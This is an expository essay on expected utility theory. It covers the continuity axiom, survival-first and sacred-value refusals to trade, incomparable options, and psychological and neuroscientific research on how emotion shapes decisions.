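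Suppose a woman prefers $100 to $1, and $1 to death. Continuity implies that at some small chance of death, she would be indifferent between $1 for certain and $100 with that risk. If the risk is any smaller, she should take the $100.

The axiom leaves open how small the risk must be. Suppose, for illustration, that she accepts an extra one-in-ten-million risk of death for each extra dollar. The additional $99 is then worth a risk of 99 in ten million, or about 1 in 100,000. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility and death is worth −10,000,000, her break-even risk p satisfies

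(1 − p) × 100 − p × 10,000,000 = 1

which gives p ≈ 0.0000099.

She can still refuse every sum of money when the risk is large. If each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last, and even unlimited wealth is worth only 5,000,000 units, she will turn down any gamble with more than a one-in-three chance of death, whatever it pays. Expected utility theory is therefore consistent with refusing to play Russian roulette for any amount of money. It conflicts only with a refusal that holds however small the risk.

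### Survival first

Someone who refuses every extra risk of death has a *lexicographic* preference. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters match. She compares her chances of survival first and considers money only if those chances are exactly equal. She would turn down $1 billion if taking it lowered her chance of living through the day from 99.9999% to 99.9998%.

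A person who refuses to accept any risk of death for more money can have preferences that are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. But her preferences violate continuity, because no probability of death makes a gamble between $100 and death exactly as good as a safe $1.

Suppose a person ranks every combination of a survival chance and a sum of money, and considers the money only when the survival chances are equal. No assignment of ordinary numbers to the combinations can reproduce her ranking. For each survival chance, $2 needs a higher number than $1, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different survival chances can't overlap, because every option with a better chance must have a higher number than every option with a worse one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as survival chances. Georg Cantor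 proved in the nineteenth century that no numbered list can contain every point between 0 and 1, though one can contain every fraction, so there are fewer fractions than survival chances.

The problem disappears when the list of options is finite, because a theorist can number them from worst to best. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that the preferences of people who satisfy every axiom except continuity can be represented by several utilities, ranked by priority. The survival-first woman has two utilities. She maximises the expected value of the first and uses the second to break ties.

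The usual reply is that hardly anyone lives like this, since people cross busy streets to pick up a $10 bill. A defender of survival-first preferences can answer that avoiding one danger often means running another. Robson gives an example based on Theodore Bergstrom's work on squirrels that store nuts. Gathering is dangerous, and a squirrel that gathers enough for a long winter has a 50% chance of surviving the autumn. One that gathers only enough for a short winter has a 75% chance, but it starves if the winter is long. If 1% of winters are long, the first squirrel has a 50% chance of seeing the spring and the second about 74%. A squirrel that cared only about staying alive would therefore gather for a short winter and risk starving in a long one.

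Similarly, the person who crosses the street for $10 may need it for medicine. A fairer test uses gains that don't help anyone survive, and people do accept the risk of driving to the cinema. Someone who put survival first would also spend almost everything she had on safety, because there is nearly always a better smoke alarm or a safer car to buy. She would consider money for its own sake only when her options gave her exactly the same chance of survival, which is rare.

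She could avoid this by ignoring risks below some threshold, such as one in a million. But a thousand risks just under that threshold add up to a risk of almost one in a thousand, which she would refuse if someone offered it all at once.

### Rare events and the topology of fear

In *The topology of fear*, Chichilnisky (2009) proposes a less extreme departure from expected utility. She thinks that it is rational to respond strongly to rare catastrophes and that the standard axioms make people look irrational when they do. She blames an axiom called *monotone continuity*, which the economist Kenneth Arrow used in his work on risk.

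Monotone continuity concerns sequences of events that shrink to nothing. Consider an asteroid more than 1 km wide hitting the Earth, then one more than 2 km wide, then 3 km, and so on. Each event includes the next, and no asteroid is big enough to belong to all of them. Suppose someone prefers plan *a* to plan *b*, and we change *a* so that it ends in her death if an asteroid more than n km wide hits. The axiom requires that she still prefer the changed *a* to *b* once n is large enough. It also requires that an equally remote change to *b* not reverse her preference.

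Arrow illustrated this with a choice between one cent and nothing. If a person prefers the cent, she should still prefer it when it comes with a small enough risk of death. He conceded that this might sound outrageous at first. At a rate of $1 for a one-in-ten-million risk of death, a cent compensates for a one-in-a-billion risk. Someone with a one-in-1,000 chance of dying this year already faces that risk about every 30 seconds.

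Chichilnisky's first theorem is that a way of ranking plans satisfies monotone continuity if and only if it is *insensitive to rare events*. A ranking is insensitive to rare events if, for any two plans, there is some probability ε such that changing the outcomes of events less likely than ε never changes which plan ranks higher. She assumes that utility is bounded, so there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

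Her second theorem describes what happens if we require the opposite. Suppose a ranking is sensitive to rare events and to frequent ones, and is also continuous and linear in utility. It must then have the form

W(f) = λ × (expected utility of f) + (1 − λ) × (value of f in the extremes)

where λ is between 0 and 1. The second term comes from what mathematicians call a *purely finitely additive measure*. Ordinary probabilities of separate events always add up to the probability that one of them happens, even if there are infinitely many. A purely finitely additive measure can give zero weight to each event in an infinite series and still give a weight of 1 to all of them together, so that its weight lies, so to speak, at the far end of the series.

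For example, suppose the possible states of the world are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Let the second term be the value that a plan's utility approaches as the state number increases, and let λ be 0.9. A safe plan yields 10 units of utility in every state. Two risky plans each yield 12 units in most states and −100 in a disaster.

| Plan | Chance of disaster | Expected utility | Value in the extremes | Combined score |
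|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Disaster in every state after the tenth | 1 in 1,024 | 11.89 | −100 | 0.70 |
| Disaster in the tenth state only | 1 in 1,024 | 11.89 | 12 | 11.90 |

Both risky plans have higher expected utility than the safe one. A person using the combined score would reject the plan in the second row, even if the disaster began after the thousandth state, because the plan's score can never rise above 0.8. But if that plan yielded 30 units in the good states instead of 12, its score would approach 17 as the risk shrank, and the person would accept it.

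This fits Chichilnisky's view of Arrow's example. She thinks a person may reasonably refuse any risk of death when only a fraction of a cent is at stake, but accept a small risk for $1 billion or for a drug that might cure an otherwise incurable cancer. Her criterion is therefore more plausible than a rule that always puts survival first.

### Whether fear needs the extra term

The two risky plans in the table carry the same chance of the same disaster, yet one scores 0.70 and the other 11.90. The extra term gives no weight to any single state, including the tenth. Chichilnisky's own example of such a measure also gives no weight to any bounded set of states.

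So the extra term does not change the choice of someone who fears a disaster in the tenth state, but a low enough utility for the disaster would. If the disaster were worth −3,000 instead of −100, the plan that risks it would have an expected utility of about 9.06, and she would choose the safe plan. Any value below −2,036 has this effect. Chichilnisky also proves that her approach and expected utility coincide when every event under consideration has at least some minimum probability. A patient who dreads a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in surgery can therefore be an ordinary maximiser of expected utility who thinks death is very bad.

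Insensitivity to rare events is also a milder property than its name suggests. In *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (2000), Chichilnisky derived a threshold probability, ε = δ/6K, below which changes to an event cannot reverse a preference between two plans. Here δ is the difference in expected utility between the plans, and K is the size of the largest possible utility, good or bad. In the choice between $100 and $1, δ is 99 and K is 10,000,000, so the threshold is about 1 in 600,000. If death were a thousand times worse, the threshold would be a thousand times smaller. So for any given probability, some finite disutility is large enough to make the risk unacceptable, but no bounded utility function can make the risk unacceptable at every probability.

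Even this depends on utility being bounded. If outcomes can be bad without limit, then for any probability, however small, some outcome is terrible enough to reverse a preference. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) shows how to extend the classical derivations of expected utility, including Savage's and von Neumann and Morgenstern's, to unbounded utilities. Unbounded utilities, however, allow variants of Nicholas Bernoulli's coin-tossing game whose expected utility is infinite. Chichilnisky keeps utility bounded to exclude such games.

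Her criterion also does not justify refusing every risk of death for $100. Suppose a lottery machine with known odds decides whether the woman dies, whatever else happens in the world, and she values the machine's gamble by its expected utility. Her small chance of death is then the same in every state, ordinary or extreme. Both parts of the formula therefore give the gamble the same value, so the woman's break-even risk is still about 1 in 100,000.

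One of the practical examples in the 2000 paper doesn't seem to need the new theory either. An electricity company wants to maximise the power it expects to deliver while minimising the chance of a blackout. If its planners treat a blackout as equivalent to losing k units of power, they will maximise

expected power − k × (probability of a blackout)

This is already an expected utility, with a penalty of k for outcomes that include a blackout.

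Chichilnisky also applies her theory to Allais's famous choices. In the version she uses, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 34% chance of $2,400. At least 65% took the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second, which violates independence. She explains this by adding a penalty for the 1% chance of nothing in the first choice.

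But suppose the same 100 numbered tickets decide all the gambles. Then the two options in each choice differ on only 34 tickets. On 33 of them, one option pays $2,500 and the other pays $2,400. On the remaining ticket, the first option pays nothing and the second pays $2,400. Because the formula for W is linear, it must give the $2,400 option the same advantage in both choices. A penalty for the unlucky ticket would have to apply to both choices, so it would not explain the pattern.

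Fear may instead change how much a small chance counts. *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) describes theories that multiply each utility by a *decision weight*, which may differ from the outcome's probability. Okasha traces their motivation to Allais, who thought a person's attitude to risk was separate from how much she valued the outcomes. He retells Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who would rather have one copy of a book than toss a coin for three copies or none. A utility theorist calls the gambler averse to risk, but he protests that he has no use for a second copy. Orthodox theorists, who favour the as-if reading of utility, regard the protest as confused.

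A frightened patient might give a 1-in-1,000 chance of death the weight of 1 in 100, while giving an even chance roughly its true weight. Her choices would differ from those of someone who merely thinks death is worse. For example, she might pay far more to reduce her risk from 1 in 1,000 to zero than from 501 in 1,000 to 500 in 1,000. Theories that weight probabilities this way give up the independence axiom, so their proponents have to answer the arguments for it, but they can keep the continuity axiom.

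### When survival is the only aim

Fear of death can also be a reason to accept expected utility. *Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a person who wants only to survive.

Suppose a lost hiker takes a path that leads to a hut with probability 0.3 and to a cave with probability 0.7. She has a 90% chance of surviving the night in the hut and a 60% chance in the cave. Her overall chance is

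0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69

This is the formula for expected utility, with the chance of surviving in each place as its utility. If she ranks every gamble by her overall chance of survival, she satisfies all four axioms. Weighting by probability needs no further justification here, because that is how chances of survival combine.

In Karni and Schmeidler's model, as Robson describes it, a person chooses a gamble over her wealth in each of several periods. She dies if her wealth falls to zero or below, and she tries to maximise her chance of surviving to the end. The utility of a given amount of wealth is then the best chance of survival she can achieve starting from that amount.

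A small example shows where these utilities come from. Suppose someone must survive one more season and will die if her food runs out. She can either use one unit of food for certain or take a gamble with even chances of using two units or none. With one unit in store, she can survive only by gambling, and her chance is ½. With two or three units, she can choose the certain option and is sure to survive.

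| Units of food at the start of the last season | Best choice | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (she is already dead) | 0 |
| 1 | Gamble | ½ |
| 2 | Play safe | 1 |
| 3 | Play safe | 1 |

In the season before, she should rank gambles over food by averaging the numbers in the last column. Two units for certain are worth 1, while a coin toss between one unit and three is worth ¾, so she is cautious even though she doesn't dislike risk itself.

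Her aim never changes, but the utility of food depends on the choices ahead of her. If the gamble were not available in the last season, one unit would be worth nothing, so she would prefer a coin toss between two units and none to one unit for certain. With the gamble available, she is indifferent between the two. An observer who saw only her choices about food might conclude that her tastes had changed.

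This person does not violate continuity because she wants only to survive. If $100 and $1 leave her equally likely to survive, she doesn't care which she gets. If she also preferred more money, but only when her chances of survival were equal, she would become the survival-first woman and violate continuity. The drive to survive therefore conflicts with expected utility only when a person has other aims as well and will not give up any safety for them.

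Snow (1985), in *Risk and Uncertainty (Utility, Decision)*, bases expected utility on the weaker wish to keep the probability of ruin below some limit. One way to connect the two is to suppose that no outcome is worth more than 0 and that ruin is worth −100 or less. A plan with an expected utility of −1 then has at most a 1% chance of ruin, since a greater chance would by itself pull the average below −1. Someone who chooses plans with a high expected utility therefore limits her risk of ruin, even if she also cares about other things.

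Natural selection probably would not produce people who want only to survive, though, because it favours those who leave more offspring. Parents, for example, will risk death to save a child. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) considers a population in which risky acts increase fertility when they succeed. In that population, people who maximised their chance of survival would eventually become a marginal group, because those who took some of the risks would have more expected offspring.

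Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, argues that selection does put survival first, but the survival of populations rather than individuals. If a population has a 1% chance of dying out in each generation, its chance of lasting 500 generations is less than 1%, however fast it grows while it lasts. A population that never runs this risk will outlive one that does, even if it grows slowly. Sinn concludes that selection allows no trade-off between survival and growth.

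This doesn't mean that each member of the population should put her own survival first. When 1% of winters are long, the most successful type of Robson's squirrels has 3% of its members store enough for a long winter, while the other 97% store only enough for a short one. Half of the well-prepared squirrels die while gathering, so only about 1.5% of the type survive a long winter. But the type survives, whereas a type whose members all maximised their own chances of survival would store too little and die out in the first long winter.

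### Sacred values

People also refuse to put a price on things other than their lives. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value *sacred* if a community treats it as beyond comparison with ordinary goods such as money. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants disapproved of him if he chose the hospital's other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so immediately. When he had to choose between two boys who each needed a transplant, they preferred him to take his time.

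Participants therefore objected partly to the administrator weighing a life against money at all. A utility function over outcomes leaves this out, because the boy lives in either case and only the administrator's deliberation differs. Participants may have inferred that a man who hesitates would choose the money next time.

Some of these refusals are less firm than they sound. Also in 2000, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner reported that people who at first called a value absolute often accepted a trade-off after thinking of counterexamples, or when the harm was small and unlikely and the benefit large. Continuity predicts such exceptions. Many people who say "never at any price" probably aren't considering a one-in-a-billion chance of a slight harm.

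Other refusals become stronger when someone offers money. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and two colleagues published experiments with 601 Israeli settlers, 719 Palestinian refugees and 535 Palestinian students. Each participant read about a hypothetical peace deal in which their own side gave up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some versions of the deal added a material benefit, such as financial aid, and in others the opposing side also gave up something it held sacred.

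Among participants who held the issue sacred, the added benefit increased anger and support for violent opposition. The other side's sacrifice reduced both, although it brought no material gain.

A very high utility for the land doesn't explain this result, because if money is worth anything at all, a deal with money should be at least as good as the same deal without it. Preferences that put land first, as survival-first preferences put life first, have the same implication, because money could still break a tie between deals that give up the same land. The obvious explanation is that money turns a painful compromise into a sale. A theorist can represent this by treating "land given up for peace" and "land sold" as different outcomes, with a lower utility for the second. The theorist can then test whether money backfires only where people hold the issue sacred and helps where they do not.

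The response to the other side's sacrifice also suggests that people who won't trade sacred values for money may trade them for a concession of the same kind. However, the deals were hypothetical, and people in a long conflict have a reason to sound immovable, since an opponent who learns that they would accept a deal will try to offer less.

### Options a person cannot rank

A refusal to trade can also mean that a person has no ranking of the two things. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz gave a test for this. Suppose a woman could become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better to her. If the two were equal in value, a small improvement to one should make it better. But if someone offers her a slightly higher salary as a clarinettist, she may still not think it the better career. Raz concludes that the careers are incomparable, meaning that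 neither is better and they are not equal.

Ruth Chang accepts the first part of this reasoning but thinks such options are still comparable. In a 2002 paper, she assumes that Mozart and Michelangelo were not equally creative, but that neither was more creative than the other. She imagines Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart. If we improve Talentlessi in tiny steps, we eventually reach someone like Michelangelo. Chang doubts that one tiny step could turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not. She therefore concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart, and calls the relation between them *parity*.

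The argument relies on small steps, as arguments about vague words do. Removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but removing enough does. John Broome argues that in cases like these it is often vague which option is better, and that we don't need a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

On either Raz's or Chang's view, completeness fails if preference is a judgment about which option is better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about the axiom. In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that without it, under certain conditions, there is still a utility function such that whenever a person prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility. But one lottery may also have a higher expected utility than another when the person has no preference between them.

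In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok got a more exact result with a set of utility functions. If a person's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set of functions such that she ranks one lottery at least as high as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If one lottery has higher expected utility under some of the functions and lower under others, she does not rank the two.

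Suppose two functions represent the woman choosing a career. The first gives more importance to music, and the second to security.

| Option | First function | Second function | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarinettist | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Clarinettist with a slightly higher salary | 10.1 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| Lawyer | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Teacher | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Coin toss between clarinettist and lawyer | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |

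She prefers the higher salary to the lower one because both functions rank it higher. The functions differ on whether either version of the clarinettist's life is better than the lawyer's, so she has no preference there, as in Raz's test. The average in the last column is a function of Aumann's kind. It gives the preferred option a higher value wherever she has a strict preference, but it also ranks the better-paid clarinettist above the lawyer, a preference she does not have.

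The set also implies that she prefers a coin toss between the other two careers to teaching, even though she does not rank teaching against either of them. This is because both functions in the set give the coin toss a higher expected utility than teaching. Some people may find this strange, since once the coin has landed she will have a career that she does not prefer to teaching.

A fixed set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, so such preferences count against a single function without showing that a person's values shift or lack structure. But when the functions disagree, the theory allows her to choose either option, which may expose her to a series of swaps that ends in a loss. That freedom also makes the theory a poor description of many refusals to trade. Raz observed that a person who would sell a friendship for money does not understand what friendship is.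 A loyal friend turns down such an offer because she thinks taking the money would be wrong, not because she finds the two options hard to compare.

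## How emotion takes part in making a decision

A loyal friend who turns down a bribe has probably not weighed the money against the friendship. The offer disgusts her, and she gives it no further thought. Expected utility theory starts later, with a person who already has a list of options, some idea of what might come of each, and preferences among the outcomes. It doesn't explain how she arrived at the list, or why she is thinking about this decision rather than another. Several psychologists and philosophers think emotion is much of the explanation. If they are right, rational choice could require emotion and still satisfy all of the theory's axioms.

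### Interrupting and noticing

In 1967 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, asked how a mind that can attend to only one thing at a time can serve many needs. It could deal with them in turn, leaving each one when the result is good enough, but some needs can't wait. A woman doing her accounts has to stop if she smells smoke, so she needs a mechanism that watches for such events while she works and can interrupt her. Simon identified this mechanism with emotion. It responds to sudden events such as a loud noise, to bodily needs such as hunger, and to thoughts that arouse anxiety.

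Fear interrupts the woman and makes her look for the fire, but it doesn't dictate what she does next, which depends on whether she finds burnt toast or a burning curtain. In *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2021) cites psychological research finding that fear seldom makes people flee at once, but turns their thinking towards the danger.

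In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), the philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued that calm decisions also depend on emotion, which limits the search for relevant facts by making some of them stand out. Someone choosing a flat has too many facts to check each one for relevance. She can use logic to work out what follows from the facts she considers, but not to decide which ones to consider. A father whose child has asthma will notice a damp patch behind the wardrobe and ignore the number of light switches. Emotion can also mislead in this way, as when a jealous man notices that his wife is late but overlooks the roadworks that could explain it.

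A utility theorist can say that all this happens before the decision, but it still affects what the person chooses. A calculation of what is worth noticing couldn't replace emotion, because the person would first have to notice the facts that the calculation needs.

### A parent at the chessboard

In *Emotional control*, Gros (2011) gives emotion a larger part, selecting the utility function itself. Gros describes a parent who plays chess. Against a rival, the parent tries to win, but against a young child, the same parent may try to lose without making it obvious. The rules are the same, but a strong move in the first game can be a poor one in the second. Gros thinks the parent's feelings determine the aim, and reasoning then finds moves that serve it. This utility function is short-term, because it lasts for a game and another replaces it when the parent gets up to cook dinner.

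People could in principle decide without emotion by working out at every moment which action best serves one lifelong goal, but Gros (2010), in *Cognition and Emotion*, argues that they have too little information, computing power and time to do so. Even ten errands can be done in 3,628,800 different orders. Forecasting is harder still, because in a chaotic system the work needed grows exponentially with how far ahead one looks. If each extra day doubled the work, a forecast for 30 days ahead would take about a billion times as much work as one for today. Other people are also hard to predict, partly because they are trying to predict us, and greater intelligence helps little if everyone else has it too.

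Gros imagines a Stone Age tribe looking for somewhere to settle. A full assessment would cover how much game the hunters could expect over the coming months, how many roots and vegetables grew nearby, and how likely a forest fire was. The tribe doesn't have the time or the data for this. It heads for a stream with sheltering rocks because the place looks welcoming. That judgment takes almost no time and uses very little of the available information.

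Part of the saving comes from using the same feeling in many situations. An angry person wants to stop being angry, whether the cause is a fly or a quarrel with her husband. She has to learn, from the relief she feels when something works, that waving a hand works for the fly but not for the quarrel. As with the forager who needs fish and roots, natural selection could supply the aim and leave the methods to be learned from experience.

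### Whether a lifelong function could be written down

Gros also doubts that anyone could formulate an overall, long-term utility function for a human or artificial intelligence that has to cope with every kind of situation, and calculate in real time how to increase it. His reasons support doubt about the calculation much better than doubt about the formulation. A goal can be simple to state and still be far too hard to maximise. In chess, for example, the objective takes one line to write down (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), but nobody can calculate the best opening move.

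The two chess games also fit a single function if the theorist writes the opponent into the outcome.

| Outcome | Utility to the parent |
|---|---|
| Beats the rival | 10 |
| Loses to the rival | 0 |
| Beats the child | 2 |
| Loses to the child after a close game | 8 |
| Loses to the child in an obviously deliberate way | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but they stay the same all evening and still lead to different moves against different opponents. On this account, the fourth number is high because the parent loves the child, so love is part of the explanation of the utility function rather than an alternative to it.

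This works less well for outcomes nobody has thought of yet. Gros stresses that the values people place on many activities can't be settled at birth, because the activities depend on what people learn and on the society they live in. A theorist can add chess to the list of outcomes once it exists, but a list that keeps growing is more useful for summarising past choices than for guiding future ones.

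Gros's own proposal is close to what he rejects. In his 2021 model, an agent decides which game to play next. After each game, it classifies the experience by abstract criteria such as satisfaction, challenge and boredom. A game might count as boring, for example, if the agent's estimated chance of winning stayed above 70% throughout. The agent's "character" is the mixture of experiences it prefers, and it chooses games so that its actual mixture comes to match. Gros offers the model as an illustration and doesn't claim that brains work this way.

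Suppose a woman spends her evenings on chess or Go, with these results:

| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess evenings | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Go evenings | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Her character | 50% | 35% | 15% |

If she divides her evenings equally between chess and Go, her experience matches her character exactly. After a week of only chess, she should switch to Go, even though neither game has changed. Giving each game a fixed number could not produce this pattern, because she would then play the game with the higher number every night.

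But a fixed function can score her evenings taken together. We square the gap between her experience and her character in each column, add the squares, and negate the sum. Playing only chess or only Go scores −350, and an equal mixture scores 0. Her wants change while the objective stays fixed, as in the model where an animal's reward for eating depends on how far its body is from a set point.

Gros contrasts his model with lifelong utility maximisation, which he treats as having as many offspring as possible. He is surely right that most people don't aim at that, but he confuses utility with fitness. A preference for a life that suits one's character can also be described by a utility function.

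### Gut feelings and four decks of cards

The neurologist Antonio Damasio gave the best-known argument that people decide badly without emotion. He studied patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Many had normal intelligence and memory, yet their jobs, marriages and finances fell apart. According to his *somatic marker hypothesis*, a person who considers an option partly relives the bodily feelings that followed similar choices in the past. A tightening stomach marks some options as bad before she has analysed them, which leaves her fewer to think about. He believed the patients had lost these signals.

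Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa Gambling Task. Players start with a loan of play money and draw 100 cards from four decks, without knowing what the decks contain or when the game will end.

| | Two bad decks | Two good decks |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on every card | $100 | $50 |
| Losses per ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result per ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

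Healthy players usually came to prefer the good decks, but the patients kept returning to the bad ones. In a 1997 experiment with ten healthy players and six patients, researchers also measured palm sweating and stopped the game at intervals to ask the players what they had worked out. The healthy players began avoiding the bad decks, and sweating when they were about to draw from one, before they could explain why. The patients never showed this anticipatory sweating, and the three who eventually worked out which decks were bad still chose them.

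In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland examined the claim about knowledge. They thought the original questions had been too vague to reveal what players knew, so they asked healthy players to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. When players were choosing well, they could nearly always report knowledge that justified their choices, and many reported it before they began to act on it. So their success can be explained without a bodily signal that carries information they aren't aware of. This doesn't rule out a role for emotion, because a player can know that a deck is bad and also dread it.

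Their results also don't explain why the patients fail. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah suggested a reason in 2005. The bad decks pay well at first and bring heavy losses only later, so players learn to prefer them and then have to give up that preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy players. The patients may therefore have trouble changing course after a run of good results. This would explain a good deal of their trouble in everyday life without any special role for gut feelings.

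### The patients who earned more

Emotion can also lead people to choose the worse option. Damasio described a patient who drove to an appointment on icy roads. Other drivers braked in panic and skidded, but he remembered that braking was a mistake, steered gently and drove on. In 2005, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether such patients would do better in a game where caution is costly (*Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*).

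The researchers compared 15 patients who had brain damage in regions that process emotion with 19 healthy people and 7 patients who had brain damage elsewhere. Each participant received $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round they could keep $1 or stake it on a coin toss that returned $2.50 on tails and nothing on heads. A $1 stake returns $1.25 on average, and someone who stakes the dollar every time has about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

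| | Emotion-related damage | Healthy | Other damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

The final amounts exaggerate the difference between the groups because they partly reflect luck. Given how often each group invested, their expected averages were about $24.20, $22.90 and $23.00. The first group had better luck than expected and the third had much worse. The investment rates are better evidence, and they differ substantially.

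Ordinary risk aversion can't easily justify the healthy participants' choices. Someone whose utility rises with the logarithm of her wealth, as Bernoulli proposed, would accept this bet if she had more than $3. The effect of the previous toss is even harder to justify. Losing a dollar hardly changes the value of the next one, and it doesn't change the odds of the next toss. Yet healthy participants invested about a third less often after a loss than after a win. Shiv and colleagues suggest that they were reacting emotionally to earlier results, which affected the first group much less.

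The patients' success at investing does not show that they were better at weighing risks. All of them had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task. They might have kept investing even if the coin had been biased against them, but the experiment included no unfavourable bet to test this. A person who is slow to stop betting after losses will do well if the bets are favourable and badly if they aren't. Shiv and colleagues add that their participants knew the odds, while players of the Iowa Gambling Task have to discover them, so emotion might help in one kind of task and hinder in the other.

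### Whether frontal damage makes people inconsistent

Both games have a right answer because the experimenter made money the goal. Choosing between juice and chocolate is a matter of taste, but a person's choices can still be inconsistent with one another. In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) asked people to choose between bundles of real food and applied GARP, the revealed-preference test that earlier identified wasteful shoppers. They tested 11 patients with ventromedial damage and 26 controls, but excluded two patients and four controls from the analysis. The patients were more likely than the controls to violate GARP.

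The finding counts against critics of utility theory, because if this region contributes emotion to choice, then people with intact emotions come closer to maximising a utility function than people without them. A patient's choices might violate the theory because her preferences are circular, or because she has an ordinary ranking that keeps changing. Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, favoured the second explanation, suggesting that these patients' values fluctuate from one trial to the next.

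Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, set out to separate the two. They asked 13 patients with ventromedial damage, 10 with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people to choose between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. In each category, participants faced all ten pairings of five items, and saw each pairing 15 times, usually over two days. Suppose a person has a transitive ranking at every moment, but the ranking varies. Then for any items X, Y and Z,

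P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1

where P is the proportion of times she chooses the first item over the second. If she takes X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% of the time, and X over Z only 30% of the time, the sum is 1.5, and no mixture of transitive rankings can explain it.

The test is needed because varying preferences can look circular. Someone who switches equally often between the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two-thirds of the time. Her usual choices form a circle although she never has a circular preference. Voters with consistent rankings can produce a circular majority in the same way.

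Yu and colleagues found significant violations in none of the 39 sets of choices from ventromedial patients, one of the 30 from people with other frontal damage, and five of the 60 from healthy people. In a separate set of one-off choices, 9.9% of the ventromedial patients' choices were inconsistent with their overall rankings, compared with 5.7% for healthy people. The ventromedial group also showed more variability than either of the other groups in a model fitted to their choices and response times.

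Someone who tosses a coin for every choice also passes the test, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5, so passing doesn't show that a person has preferences. But the patients were not choosing at random. Four patients whose results the researchers print in full chose some items over others in 14 or 15 of the 15 trials, though some of their other choices were close to even.

The effects of this damage are also small where researchers find them at all, and patients in these studies still make decisions readily, according to *Economic and social values in the brain*, a 2023 review. Other regions are involved too. When Yu and colleagues tested one-off choices, people with other frontal damage were about as inconsistent as the ventromedial patients. Violations of GARP also become more common with age, as they did in the Dutch panel, and *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (2019)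 cites evidence linking them to less grey matter in another part of the frontal lobe.

A ranking that varies from trial to trial is still evidence against a fixed utility function, even if it is transitive every time. This also applies to healthy people, though to a lesser degree, since their choices vary when they choose between the same two paintings 15 times.

### One scale of value in the brain

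Under the mentalist reading, the brain is a natural place to look for utility. A customer in a pastry shop has to compare a tart's fruit with an éclair's cream. *Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) describes the idea that the brain does this by converting both into a common currency.

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published the most influential evidence in 2006. They offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts while recording from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. A monkey might choose one drop of its favourite juice about as often as three drops of the other, which suggests the two amounts are worth the same to it. Some neurons responded to the value of the juice the monkey chose, so they fired about equally for one drop of the first and three of the second. Their activity did not track the amount of liquid or the side of the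 screen it appeared on. Other neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, or which juice the monkey took.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that researchers had been too quick to conclude that neurons here, or anywhere else in the brain, represent economic value. A neuron that seems to track value may instead be tracking attention or arousal, since a monkey is likely to be more alert when it expects a better drink. They also pointed out that an animal can learn which action to take without learning what each option is worth. Someone who always buys the same coffee on her way to work may be repeating what has gone well before, without assigning a value to coffee or tea. People's preferences also change with how someone presents the options, which would be odd if they were looking up stored values.

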